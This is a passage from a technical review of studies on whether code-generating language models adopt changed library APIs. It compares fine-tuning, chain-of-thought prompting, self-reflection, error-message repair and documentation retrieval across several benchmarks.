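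The best 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than both 32-billion-parameter models. Its lead over the R1 model was half a point, or about three problems, which is too small to be meaningful, and its 3-point lead over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could also be chance. With five attempts, the trained model tied with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and fell slightly behind the R1 model. The larger models did not receive the same training, so the result shows that training can make up for a difference in size, but not that a small trained model is as good as a large trained one.

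These scores also come from the ordinary tests rather than UPass, so they don't show whether an answer used the changed function and can't be compared with those of Liu, Pandit and colleagues. Wu and colleagues corrected mistakes in some of the tests and problem statements as well. They report that this raised DeepSeek-Coder 1.5 from 46.8 to 59.1 percent, but 46.8 is its original score without documentation. With documentation, it originally scored 50.9, so the actual rise is about 8 points, and part of that may come from a different prompt.

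The evidence that training made the model use changed functions more often is therefore mostly a matter of examples. One CodeUpdateArena change gives Python's `math.degrees` a second parameter, so that it can convert angles from gradians (400 to a full circle) as well as from radians. Asked to write such a conversion, the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B planned its own formula and got it wrong by a factor of two. After training, it passed the unit to the updated function:

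```python
return math.degrees(angle, unit)
```

Wu and colleagues also wrote 20 problems that each involved several changed functions. The model solved 7 of them before training and 12 after, while the 32-billion-parameter R1 model solved 13.

Most of the trained model's remaining failures had nothing to do with the API change. In one problem, it had to calculate a pendulum's position from its starting angle and length, gravity, and the time. The model's code converted the angle, multiplied the result by its sine, and ignored the length, gravity and time.

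## Chain-of-thought prompting

Ashik and colleagues also tested whether models follow a change better if they reason about it first. Their chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to analyse the update description and the documentation before writing code. Researchers first used this technique for problems in mathematics and logic. They later found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could be enough to start a model reasoning, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025).

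The instruction could help because a model's own reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. A model that goes straight to a `violinplot` call starts the call the way it saw most often in training, and `bw` is a likely next word when it reaches the smoothing parameter. If it first writes that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` replace `bw`, the new names appear right before the code and become more likely. Ashik and colleagues hoped that this step would expose conflicts with stored knowledge before they caused errors. Bae and colleagues found that sufficiently large models represent such conflicts internally, so reasoning may be able to expose them.

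### What the instruction added

With chain-of-thought prompting, the average adoption rate rose from 92.9 to 94.3 percent and the average executable rate from 66.4 to 67.9 percent. Ashik and colleagues report these gains as 1.57 and 2.34 percent, which are relative increases. The gain in adoption is much smaller than the error rate of GPT-5 mini, the judge. The published counts add up to 72 more running answers out of 2,970, which raises the end-to-end rate from 57.6 to 60.1 percent. The table shows how many of each model's 270 answers adopted the change and ran.

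| Model | Description and documentation | With the instruction to reason | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 167 | 163 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 184 | 193 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 187 | 189 | +2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 167 | 188 | +21 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 112 | 131 | +19 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 163 | 167 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87 | 94 | +7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 149 | 142 | −7 |
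| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 146 | 152 | +6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 155 | 163 | +8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 195 | 202 | +7 |

Across the 33 combinations of model and kind of change, the executable rate rose in 19, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time.

The average gain comes entirely from three of the 33 combinations of model and type of API change. The executable rate rose from 14.3 to 30.8 percent for CodeLlama-13B on modifications, from 66.7 to 86.7 percent for CodeLlama-7B on deprecations, and from 66.7 to 86.8 percent for the smallest R1 model on deprecations. In the other 30 combinations, it fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

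CodeLlama-13B's result on modifications alone accounts for about a third of the gain. If the layout of the model's answers caused its score to collapse earlier when it was given the documentation, the partial recovery may have little to do with API changes, because an instruction to reason first also changes the layout. The other ten models gained only 0.6 points on average on modifications, where a model is most likely to revert to the old usage and the case for reasoning first is strongest.

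### Reasoning with only a version number

Misra and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting in GitChameleon 2.0, where the prompt gives the library's version but no documentation. Reasoning might matter more there, because the model has to work out for itself which rules apply. Of the 20 models they tested with and without chain-of-thought prompting, 7 did better with it and 13 did worse. The table shows results for ten of the 20 models, in percent. The API hit rate is the share of answers that call every function in the reference solution.

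| Model | Solved, direct answer | Solved, reasoning first | API hit rate, direct | API hit rate, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| o3-mini | 44.5 | 50.9 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 50.3 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | 36.0 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| o1 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
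| codex-mini | 48.5 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 24.1 | 44.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 11.9 | 43.1 | 32.1 |

With 328 problems, a difference of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. None of the gains is larger than that, including Llama 3.1's 6.4 points, but six of the losses are.

The answer format probably causes part of the damage. The prompt's instructions were to think step by step, then give the solution in a code block and write nothing after it. The output settings, however, required two fields, first "Answer", a single text, and then "Steps", a list of texts. A model that fills in the fields in that order writes its code before its reasoning, so the reasoning cannot improve the code. A model that follows the prompt instead may put its reasoning into the answer field, which is the only field the benchmark grades, or leave part of the program among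 the steps.

The API hit rates fit this explanation. With the instruction, GPT-4.1-mini solved about half as many problems as it did without it, but called the right functions almost as often. If the reasoning had led it to the wrong version of a library, the hit rate should have dropped much further. The pattern for o1 is similar. In one of the printed failures, GPT-4.1 had to add a method to a class that the problem supplied. It called the library correctly but left the class out of its answer, so the program could not run.

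Another experiment by the same researchers supports the same conclusion. They asked models to pick out and explain one to three key terms from the problem, then sent a second request for the code alone. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3 points lower than when answering directly and GPT-4.1-nano scored 1 point lower, so analysing a problem first does not by itself make these models' code much worse. GPT-4o dropped from 49.1 to 29.6 percent, though it had handled the step-by-step prompt well. The wording and layout of a prompt can evidently matter more than whether it asks for reasoning.

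The format can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had to fill in the same fields as the smaller models and scored about the same as before. Some failures were errors about library versions. One problem asked for a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, in PyTorch 1.9.0, which did not yet have it as `torch.special.i1`. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a code comment that this version did have it, and made the program stop with an error if it was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used SciPy's version of the function and solved the problem. A model that misremembers a library's history can still make this kind of mistake when it reasons step by step.

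Misra and colleagues don't break down the chain-of-thought failures by cause. They could test whether the output fields are responsible by rerunning the same models with the reasoning field first, or with no fields.

### When the prompt already explains the change

Ashik and colleagues extracted code from ordinary text answers, so fixed fields can't have held back their models. A likelier reason for the small gains is that the prompt left little to work out. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe the value of reasoning with a formula from information theory:

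```
value of the reasoning = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)
```

X is the prompt, C the reasoning and Y the correct code. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the correct code given only the prompt, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning is added. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so reasoning can reduce it by at most H(Y | X). Adding documentation to the prompt lowers H(Y | X). A model that hasn't seen the reference page for `numpy.unique_values` can only guess the function's parameters and result. With the signature and a working example in the prompt, little uncertainty about the call remains for reasoning to remove.

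The formula assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the reasoning. Jin and colleagues used the share of problems solved as a stand-in for these quantities, which they did not calculate. They tested six models on six sets of Python problems that do not involve library changes. The table shows the average percentage solved.

| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Plan written by GPT-5 mini | Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 |
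|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.7 | 43.6 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.5 | 45.7 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

All six models did worse when they reasoned on their own, some slightly and others clearly. Jin and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that it often introduced faulty logic or ruled out good solutions. At least half of the drop for the two Qwen3 models comes from BigCodeBench, a set of problems that call many different library functions. The two models have identical published scores on that set, 31.8 percent without the chain-of-thought sentence and 14.2 percent with it, so one pair may be a copying error.

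Plans from a stronger model helped, especially for weaker models. These plans supply knowledge that the weaker model lacks and may contain part of the solution. Documentation serves a similar purpose when an API has changed.

The French study *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, by De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues, shows how much a model's success depends on whether the prompt spells out the change. The researchers invented a version of NumPy in which every function was renamed, either by adding `_v2` (`np.mean_v2`) or by capitalising the first letter (`np.Mean`). Models from the Qwen3.5 family had up to ten attempts at each of 159 NumPy problems. One kind of documentation stated the renaming rule, and another only listed the new names and their parameters.

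With the capital letters, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 47 percent of the problems when the documentation stated the rule and 14 percent when it only listed the names. The 35-billion-parameter model solved 68 and 36 percent. The gap was smaller with `_v2`, where the 9-billion-parameter model solved 55 and 46 percent. Reasoning might help a model work out an unstated rule from a list of names, but this experiment did not test that. Every prompt in the study by Ashik and colleagues included the update description, so their models never had to do this.

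*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests a similar effect outside programming. It measures how much each step of a model's reasoning changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Without a hint in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B usually wrote at least one step that durably changed this chance by 10 percentage points or more. With a hint, it still wrote out its reasoning, but mostly without any such step. A reference page with a usable example is a strong hint, so reasoning about it may likewise do little more than repeat what the prompt contains.

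Correct reasoning also doesn't guarantee correct code. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examined 210 pairs of reasoning and code and found errors in 18.5 percent of the programs written after correct reasoning, mainly because the model did not follow its plan. Unclear requirements and missing context were the main outside causes of poor reasoning. Documentation supplies the missing context, but a model can still describe a new parameter correctly and then leave it out of the call.

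### Models that already reason

Some newer models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do not need the instruction because their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before they answer. The four R1 models in the study by Ashik and colleagues also do this, so they would probably reason at length even without the instruction.

The study doesn't show that models trained to reason benefit less from the chain-of-thought instruction, because almost none of the models benefited much. With the instruction, 14 more of the R1 models' 1,080 answers ran, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 58 more of the other seven models' 1,890 answers, a gain of 3.1 points. But CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B accounted for 40 of those 58. The remaining five models gained 18 answers out of 1,350, also 1.3 points.

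When instructed to reason, the three DeepSeek-Coder models, which had no training in it, wrote code that ran for 67 percent of the API changes, compared with 51 percent for the R1 models, which were trained to reason. The two families also differ in how much code they were trained on, so this comparison can't show whether training a model to reason works better than asking it to.

Among the three OpenAI reasoning models in GitChameleon 2.0, o3-mini gained 6 points with the step-by-step prompt, while o1 lost 10 and codex-mini lost 16.5. These models reason before they fill in any fields, so the order of the fields matters less for them. The extra list of steps may still have disrupted the final answer.

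A fairer comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. When Cipollone and colleagues did this for three models, reasoning made a version number in the prompt only slightly more useful. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt to make reasoning models skip the long reasoning they normally write. When the models could make several attempts at a problem, they did about as well or better without it, and at an equal total length of output they mostly did better. Long reasoning is therefore not always the best use of extra text, but this may not hold for a programmer who asks only once.

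Other kinds of training also change how a model responds to the instruction. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which only continue text, with versions trained further to follow requests. They put "Think step by step" in a comment before each HumanEval problem. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B improved its score from 9.8 to 23.2 percent, while the score of the version trained to follow requests fell from 64.6 to 49.4 percent.

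Longer answers caused part of the fall. Ghoshal and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, or word fragments, and the extra explanation raised the share of answers that exceeded the limit from 1.2 to 9.1 percent. All of those answers failed. But answers within the limit also passed about 14 points less often, so the reasoning must have made the code itself worse. The loss shrank to 0.6 points for the model with 7 billion weights, and the model with 14 billion gained 2.4 points, but neither change is statistically significant.

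Both studies tested the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. The chain-of-thought instruction lowered its HumanEval score by 1.8 points. With documentation of the changed APIs, 4 fewer of the model's 270 answers ran when the prompt included the instruction. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

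## Self-reflection and error messages

The fourth prompt that Ashik and colleagues tried adds a self-reflection instruction after the chain-of-thought one. In the version for deprecations, the model has to verify four things once it has written the code:

1. The deprecated or removed function does not appear in the code.
2. The code uses the replacement correctly, with all its required parameters.
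3. The code has no unsupported or invented arguments.
4. The code is valid Python and can run.

If a check fails, the model has to write the code again and repeat the checks. The last line is an instruction to output only the final, verified code.

Ashik and colleagues call this a two-stage process, in which the model writes a first version and then reviews it. But their printed prompt asks for everything in one answer, and a model can only reread text it has already written. If it follows the prompt's last line, it may never write a first version, in which case the four checks become rules to follow while writing. The R1 models can draft and check code in the long reasoning they write before an answer. The other models can do this only if they write out the reasoning that the chain-of-thought instruction asks for.

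The model also can't fully carry out the fourth check, because it can't run the code. It can only read the code and judge whether it would work.

### Where the gain comes from

Adding reasoning and checks raised the average executable rate from 66.4 percent with documentation alone to 73.9 percent. This is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, which Ashik and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 11.33 percent. The end-to-end rate, calculated from their counts, rose from 57.6 to 67.1 percent, or 282 more running answers out of 2,970. The chain-of-thought instruction added 72 of these and the checks added 210. Ashik and colleagues did not test the checks without the chain-of-thought instruction, so the effect of the checks alone is unknown.

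The executable rate rose on average by 1.6 percentage points for deprecations (a relative gain of 2.1 percent), 9.7 points for modifications (16.8 percent) and 11.2 points for additions (17.5 percent). The gains varied widely between models, so the next table separates the models that improved most from the rest. It gives the number of answers that adopted the change and ran.

| Kind of change and models | Answers | Documentation | With reasoning | With reasoning and checks |
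|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecations, all 11 models | 495 | 362 (73.1%) | 381 (77.0%) | 384 (77.6%) |
| Modifications, CodeLlama-13B | 128 | 17 (13.3%) | 36 (28.1%) | 77 (60.2%) |
| Modifications, the other ten models | 1,280 | 682 (53.3%) | 696 (54.4%) | 759 (59.3%) |
| Additions, the four R1 models | 388 | 155 (39.9%) | 153 (39.4%) | 256 (66.0%) |
| Additions, the other seven models | 679 | 496 (73.0%) | 518 (76.3%) | 518 (76.3%) |

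Most of the gain came from five of the 33 combinations of model and kind of change, namely CodeLlama-13B on modifications and the four R1 models on additions. These five account for 161 of the 282 additional answers that ran and about 64 percent of the rise in the average executable rate, but only 17 percent of all answers. In the other 28 combinations, the end-to-end rate rose by 4.9 points, of which the checks themselves added 2.7.

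The checks probably helped a little with modifications, where checks on parameters should matter most. Excluding CodeLlama-13B, they raised the share of running answers by about 5 percentage points, and nine of the ten remaining models improved. On additions, the seven models outside the R1 family wrote the same number of running answers with and without the checks. On deprecations, the checks added three running answers. Nearly all the deprecation answers already called the replacement, and the remaining failures came mostly from errors that the checks did not remove.

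Ashik and colleagues suggest that self-reflection gives the model the easier task of verifying code, so it notices errors it missed while writing. They examined failures only for the prompt with the checks, so it's unclear which errors the checks removed. Many errors of the kinds the checks describe remained, including 208 answers with wrong parameters.

The large gains in the five combinations may have a simpler cause, though no one has tested it: the instruction to output only the final code could have made the code easier to extract. Extraction by pattern matching is harder when a model writes explanations, drafts and several blocks of code. This explanation would fit CodeLlama-13B, whose results had collapsed when the researchers added the documentation. It fits the R1 models less well, because the same extraction worked on their answers to deprecations, where about 80 percent or more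 of the adopting answers from the three larger models ran without the checks. However, the prompts for additions are worded slightly differently, so the answers may have differed in layout too.

Alternatively, the fourth check may have prompted the R1 models to complete their examples, for instance by adding missing imports or input data. Running the same models with only the last line of the instruction, and no checks, would help separate the two explanations.

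### What an error message adds

A model that rereads its code checks it against the same stored knowledge that produced it. If that knowledge includes `scipy.histogram`, the model will accept the call again unless the documentation in the prompt overrides what it learned. An error message comes from the installed library, so it can contradict the model's stored knowledge. It usually also names the line that failed, which helps because models often fail to find mistakes they could correct if someone pointed them out. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) recounts this result from Tyen and colleagues.

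Misra and colleagues tested this kind of repair, called self-debugging, in GitChameleon 2.0. When a model's direct answer failed, they ran that answer on the problem's short visible test and gave the model the error message, along with the model's explanation of its code. The model then wrote a new answer, which they graded on the hidden tests. The table gives the results, in percent, for seven of the 20 models.

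| Model | Hidden tests, direct | Hidden tests, after repair | Visible test, direct | Visible test, after repair | API hit rate, direct | API hit rate, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 67.7 | 35.1 | 74.4 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | 70.4 | 50.6 | 79.0 | 43.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.2 | 52.1 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 41.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65.9 | 55.8 | 75.9 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
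| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 73.8 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| o1 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Every model improved on the hidden tests, by 11 to 34 points except for o1, which gained 6.4. Chain-of-thought prompting in the same benchmark made most models worse. Some of the weakest models gained the most, and GPT-4.1-nano even overtook GPT-4.1. The error message evidently gave the small models something they lacked and could use.

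One of the repairs shows how this works. GPT-4.5 had to compute the matrix exponential, a function of a square matrix, for a whole batch of matrices in SciPy 1.8.1. It passed the batch to SciPy in a single call and explained that SciPy would handle each matrix separately. SciPy's developers added that ability in version 1.9.0, so the explanation was right for later versions, but version 1.8.1 raised an error:

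```
ValueError: expected a square matrix
```

The error message doesn't mention versions, but it showed GPT-4.5 that the function accepts only one matrix at a time. In its second answer, the model called the function on each matrix and combined the results. Rereading its first answer would not have helped, since its explanation had already presented the mistake as correct.

The API hit rate changed by less than 3 points for 17 of the 20 models, so the repairs rarely switched the code to the benchmark's target function. Most either corrected how the code used a function, as in the SciPy example, or solved the task another way.

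Self-debugging helped most on problems involving new features, where the success rate rose from 25–50 percent for direct answers to 50–65 percent after repair. For changes in behaviour, it rose only from 55–65 to 60–80 percent. A call to a function that the installed version lacks fails immediately, with a message that names the function. A call whose behaviour has changed may run without an error, so the model gets feedback on the mistake only if the visible test checks for it.

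The visible test also makes the task easier than ordinary programming. For the seaborn problem, the test that rejected GPT-4o mini's `bw=1.5` came with this message:

```
AssertionError: bw parameter should not be used. Use bw_method and bw_adjust instead.
```

This error message describes the update. A programmer who ran the code without the benchmark's test would just get a chart. Misra and colleagues don't report how many visible tests contain hints like this one, so the gains may overstate how much a library's own messages can help.

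Some repairs also passed only the visible test. The 17 models in the main comparison scored on average about 6 points higher on the visible test than on the hidden ones before self-debugging, and about 11 points higher afterwards. The gap widened for every model. A model shown one failing case can write code that handles that case and little else. Still, most of the improvement carried over to the hidden tests.

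### Compiler messages and recent models

The models in GitChameleon 2.0 date from 2025 or earlier. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still depend heavily on error messages when a Rust API has changed. Each of their problems asks for a small command-line program that has to use a recently updated library function. Rust code has to pass through a compiler, which checks it and translates it into a form the computer can run. Whenever the compiler rejected a program, the researchers gave its messages to the model and asked for a correction, up to 15 times. In another version of the experiment, the model got compiler messages while it was still writing the program.

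| Model | Solved without compiler messages | Solved with messages after each full program | Solved with messages during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 36.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 26.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
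| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 10.0% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Compiler messages raised every model's score by 33 to 52 points. The scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 answers per model. With that sample size, the gains can't be chance, but many of the differences between the last two columns could be.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the model error messages while it is still writing, by filling the unfinished parts of a program with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler can check it. Half of the errors surfaced within 3 lines of the mistake, compared with 89 lines when the compiler had to wait for the whole file. The method is slower to report unknown names and missing functions, which outdated code often causes. The model might still define an unknown function further down, so the system holds the error back. These two types made up about 90 percent of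 the errors with the longest delays.

Error messages will probably help less in Python than in Rust, because Rust's compiler checks every call before the program runs, even in unused functions, while Python finds most faulty calls only when it reaches them. *PROBE* (2026) found that, among several languages, compiler messages helped most in Rust, which it attributes to the detail of the messages and to the models' weaker first attempts in that language. Across the languages, the messages helped far more than adding a worked example to the prompt.

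### Outdated calls that raise no error

Running the code reveals only some outdated usage. The table compares four of the changes described so far.

| Outdated code | What happens in the new version | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `scipy.histogram(ages, bins=3)` in SciPy 1.12.0 or later | The program stops with an error | Running the code |
| `seaborn.violinplot(..., bw=1.5)` in seaborn 0.13.0 | Seaborn draws the chart | A search for the old parameter |
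| `numpy.unique(array)` when the user asked for `numpy.unique_values` | NumPy returns the distinct values | A search for the requested name |
| Code that relies on the text `"0"` counting as false, in NumPy 2.0.0 or later | The program continues with the opposite result | A test with that input |

Developers often make a deprecated function print a warning for several releases before they remove it. The program still runs, so a system that reacts only to crashes will miss the warning. Giving the model warnings as well as errors would catch some outdated calls, but not the last two cases in the table, because `numpy.unique` isn't deprecated and the change in how NumPy treats `"0"` produces no message.

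In the middle two cases, self-reflection could work better than running the code if the prompt contains the documentation. The first of the four checks is whether an old function is still in the code, which a model can tell by reading. Error messages are better for mistakes in the call itself, such as a wrong argument or a misunderstood return value. Combining the two would make sense, but Ashik and colleagues never gave a model the error from its failed code, and Misra and colleagues based their self-debugging on the error message rather than on documentation.

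### Correction without outside evidence

Research on ordinary programming problems, where no library has changed, mostly finds that models don't reliably improve their code without outside feedback on what is wrong. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) estimated how unsure a model was about its code and had it rewrite the uncertain answers. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points in five of six set-ups. When verification of the code was used to choose which answers to rewrite, accuracy rose by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench, with the largest gains for the weakest models.

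Part of the difficulty is that models overlook their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors, mostly in mathematical reasoning, either as their own output or as someone else's. The models corrected far fewer errors that appeared to be their own, a blind spot that the paper puts at 64.5 percent on average. They corrected more when a word such as "But" or "However" was added after the error, so they had an ability to correct errors that they weren't using. An instruction to check the code may work in a similar way, which could explain the small gains that Ashik and colleagues found on modifications.

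A model can also write its own tests and run its code on them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, asked four models for ten tests per problem and gave them the details of each failure. They repeated the experiment with the benchmark's own correct tests. These are the percentages of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds of repair:

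| Model | First answer | Repair with the model's own tests | Repair with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 73.8 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse when they revised their code using their own tests than when they kept their first answer. Between 85 and 90 percent of the expected results in those tests were right, but for about half of the problems at least one of the ten tests was wrong. Correct programs then failed a faulty test, and the models often changed the program to pass it. Telling a model only that its code had failed usually did less harm. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried giving the models the values of the variables at each step of a run, without saying whether the result was right. This changed the HumanEval+ scores by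 less than 2 points in either direction and slightly raised all four models' scores on harder competition problems.

A test that a model writes for a changed function may rely on the same outdated assumption as its code. A model trained on NumPy code from before version 2.3 might write a test that expects `numpy.unique_values` to return sorted results, then wrongly change a correct program because the order differs. Running the code is still useful because some errors, such as a missing function, come from the library rather than the test.

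Showing a model its failed code can do harm on its own. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each method then had four more attempts:

| What the model got before each new attempt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 26 |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and general remarks in place of test results | 11 |
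| Its failed code and the actual test results | 26 |

The test results only offset the harm from the failed code, so starting afresh worked just as well. The result might be different for a changed API. Fresh attempts help when the model can sometimes find the answer unaided, but they give it no information about a parameter that developers added after its training, whereas an error message might.

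The errors a model can repair also depend on its size. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, tested models with 1 to 3 billion weights and gave them the error message after each failed run. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights rose from 46.7 to 57.3 percent on HumanEval. The repairs mostly fixed invalid code and undefined names. They rarely fixed wrong results, for which the message shows only that a test failed. Outdated calls often produce more explicit messages, such as the one for `scipy.histogram`. In GitChameleon 2.0, where the models were much larger and some test messages contained hints, self-debugging also removed 60 to 70 percent of the failed test conditions.

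McAndrews also found that the process had to stop as soon as the code passed, because each further round broke more correct programs than it repaired. A model that checks its code without running it has no passing result to use as a stopping point, and Ashik and colleagues applied their four checks to every answer, including those that would have run anyway. This may have broken some working answers. For example, CodeLlama-7B wrote 39 running answers on deprecations with the reasoning instruction and 33 once the checks were added. But the study used a single answer per prompt, so chance could explain the difference.

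*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that newer models may correct themselves better than those in the early results from 2023. It also argues that a critique from a second model adds no outside evidence if both models have the same information. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests for 32 especially hard problems. All four improved, and the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved more consistently than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. In GitChameleon 2.0, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 gained less than any other model.

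*ReflexiCoder* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to examine and correct its code within a single answer, so it doesn't have to run the code when responding to a user. This training could make the checks in a self-reflection prompt more effective. But it wouldn't cover later library changes, so the model would still need documentation or an error message to detect that its code is out of date.

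## Documentation the model has to find

Ashik and colleagues put the right reference page into every prompt that included documentation. Ordinary requests for code seldom include such a page, so the system has to find it. The usual method is retrieval, a search that runs before the model writes its answer.

### How retrieval works and where it can fail

Suppose a user wants code that counts how many people fall into each of three equal age ranges. The right function is `numpy.histogram`, but the request doesn't name it. A retrieval system works in four steps:

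1. It splits the library's documentation into pieces, for example one for each function or one for every few paragraphs. An unlucky cut can separate a function's signature from its examples.
2. It builds an index. An embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers, and pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. If the index covers a different version of the library, every later step works with the wrong information.
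3. It turns the request into numbers in the same way and fetches the closest pieces, often three or five. Pages about other ways of counting may be closer than the page for `numpy.histogram`.
4. It adds these pieces to the prompt. The model may then use a function from the wrong piece, or write the call it learned in training anyway.

Liu, Peng and colleagues measured how much these steps lower a model's score. In the tests described so far, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B documentation for only the function each NovelAPIBench problem required. They then repeated the test with a search over the documentation of all the new and changed functions in the same field, including functions that no problem used, and gave the model the five closest pieces. With every kind of documentation available, its score on the 1,670 problems fell from 71.4 to 51.0 percent. Across the five combinations of documentation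 they compared, the score fell by 17 to 24 points.

For 960 of the problems, the search found the right function whichever of four combinations it was searching. Most combinations lost points even there:

| Documentation | Change in score with retrieval, 960 problems |
|---|---|
| Signature | −3.9 points |
| Signature and prose | Almost none |
| Signature and examples | −6.6 points |
| Everything | −6.4 points |

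With everything available, retrieval reduced the number of problems the model solved by about 340. Only about 60 of that drop came from the 960 problems where all four searches found the function. The rest came from the other 710, where at least one search missed it.

Liu, Peng and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the smaller loss. The search may fetch only part of a function's documentation, such as an example without the signature, or the pieces about other functions may distract the model. It is unclear from the results which matters more. A signature is short and probably fits into one piece, so distraction seems the likelier cause of the 3.9-point loss with signatures alone. But the loss was almost zero with signatures and prose, even though the model also saw pieces about other functions.

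A further test could separate the causes by giving the model the right function's complete documentation alongside the same distracting pieces. If partial documentation is the cause, the retrieval system should fetch a function's whole entry as soon as one piece of it matches, but if the distracting pieces are the cause, it should fetch fewer pieces.

### Retrieval for functions newer than the model

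Liang and colleagues tested retrieval on Rust API changes made after the models' training cutoffs. An embedding model searched their documentation of these changes, and GPT-4o mini summarised the results for the model under test. Across five models, the average share of problems solved rose from 34.9 percent without information to 48.4 percent with retrieval. They report an average of 57.7 percent when the models were given the correct entry directly, and conclude that retrieval closes about 60 percent of the gap between having no information and having the correct entry.

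That last figure doesn't belong in the comparison. For each of the five models, it is identical to the score that Liang and colleagues report for all 588 changes, old and new. Three of the five models also took part in the earlier test on the 220 problems from after the cutoffs:

| Model | No information | Retrieval | Correct entry, as published beside the retrieval scores | Correct entry, 220 problems after the cutoff |
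|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 35.6% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.0% | 46.5% | 54.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.7% | 42.9% | 55.3% | 42.7% |

Retrieval did as well as supplying the correct entry (last column) for two models and 8 points better for o1-mini. GPT-4o mini's summaries may have helped by removing irrelevant material. But Liang and colleagues don't specify which problems they used for the retrieval test, so the columns may not be comparable. The 13.5-point gain from retrieval is sound, but the remaining gap between retrieval and supplying the correct entry is unknown.

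### Searching a prepared index or the web

Most of the library versions in GitChameleon 2.0 were already in the models' training data, so retrieval on this benchmark helps a model identify the rules of a particular version rather than learn new ones. Misra and colleagues indexed 536 documents, one to three for each of the 328 problems, and retrieved the three closest to each request. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5 percent when it answered directly to 58.5 percent with retrieval, and four other commercial models gained 6 to 9 points.

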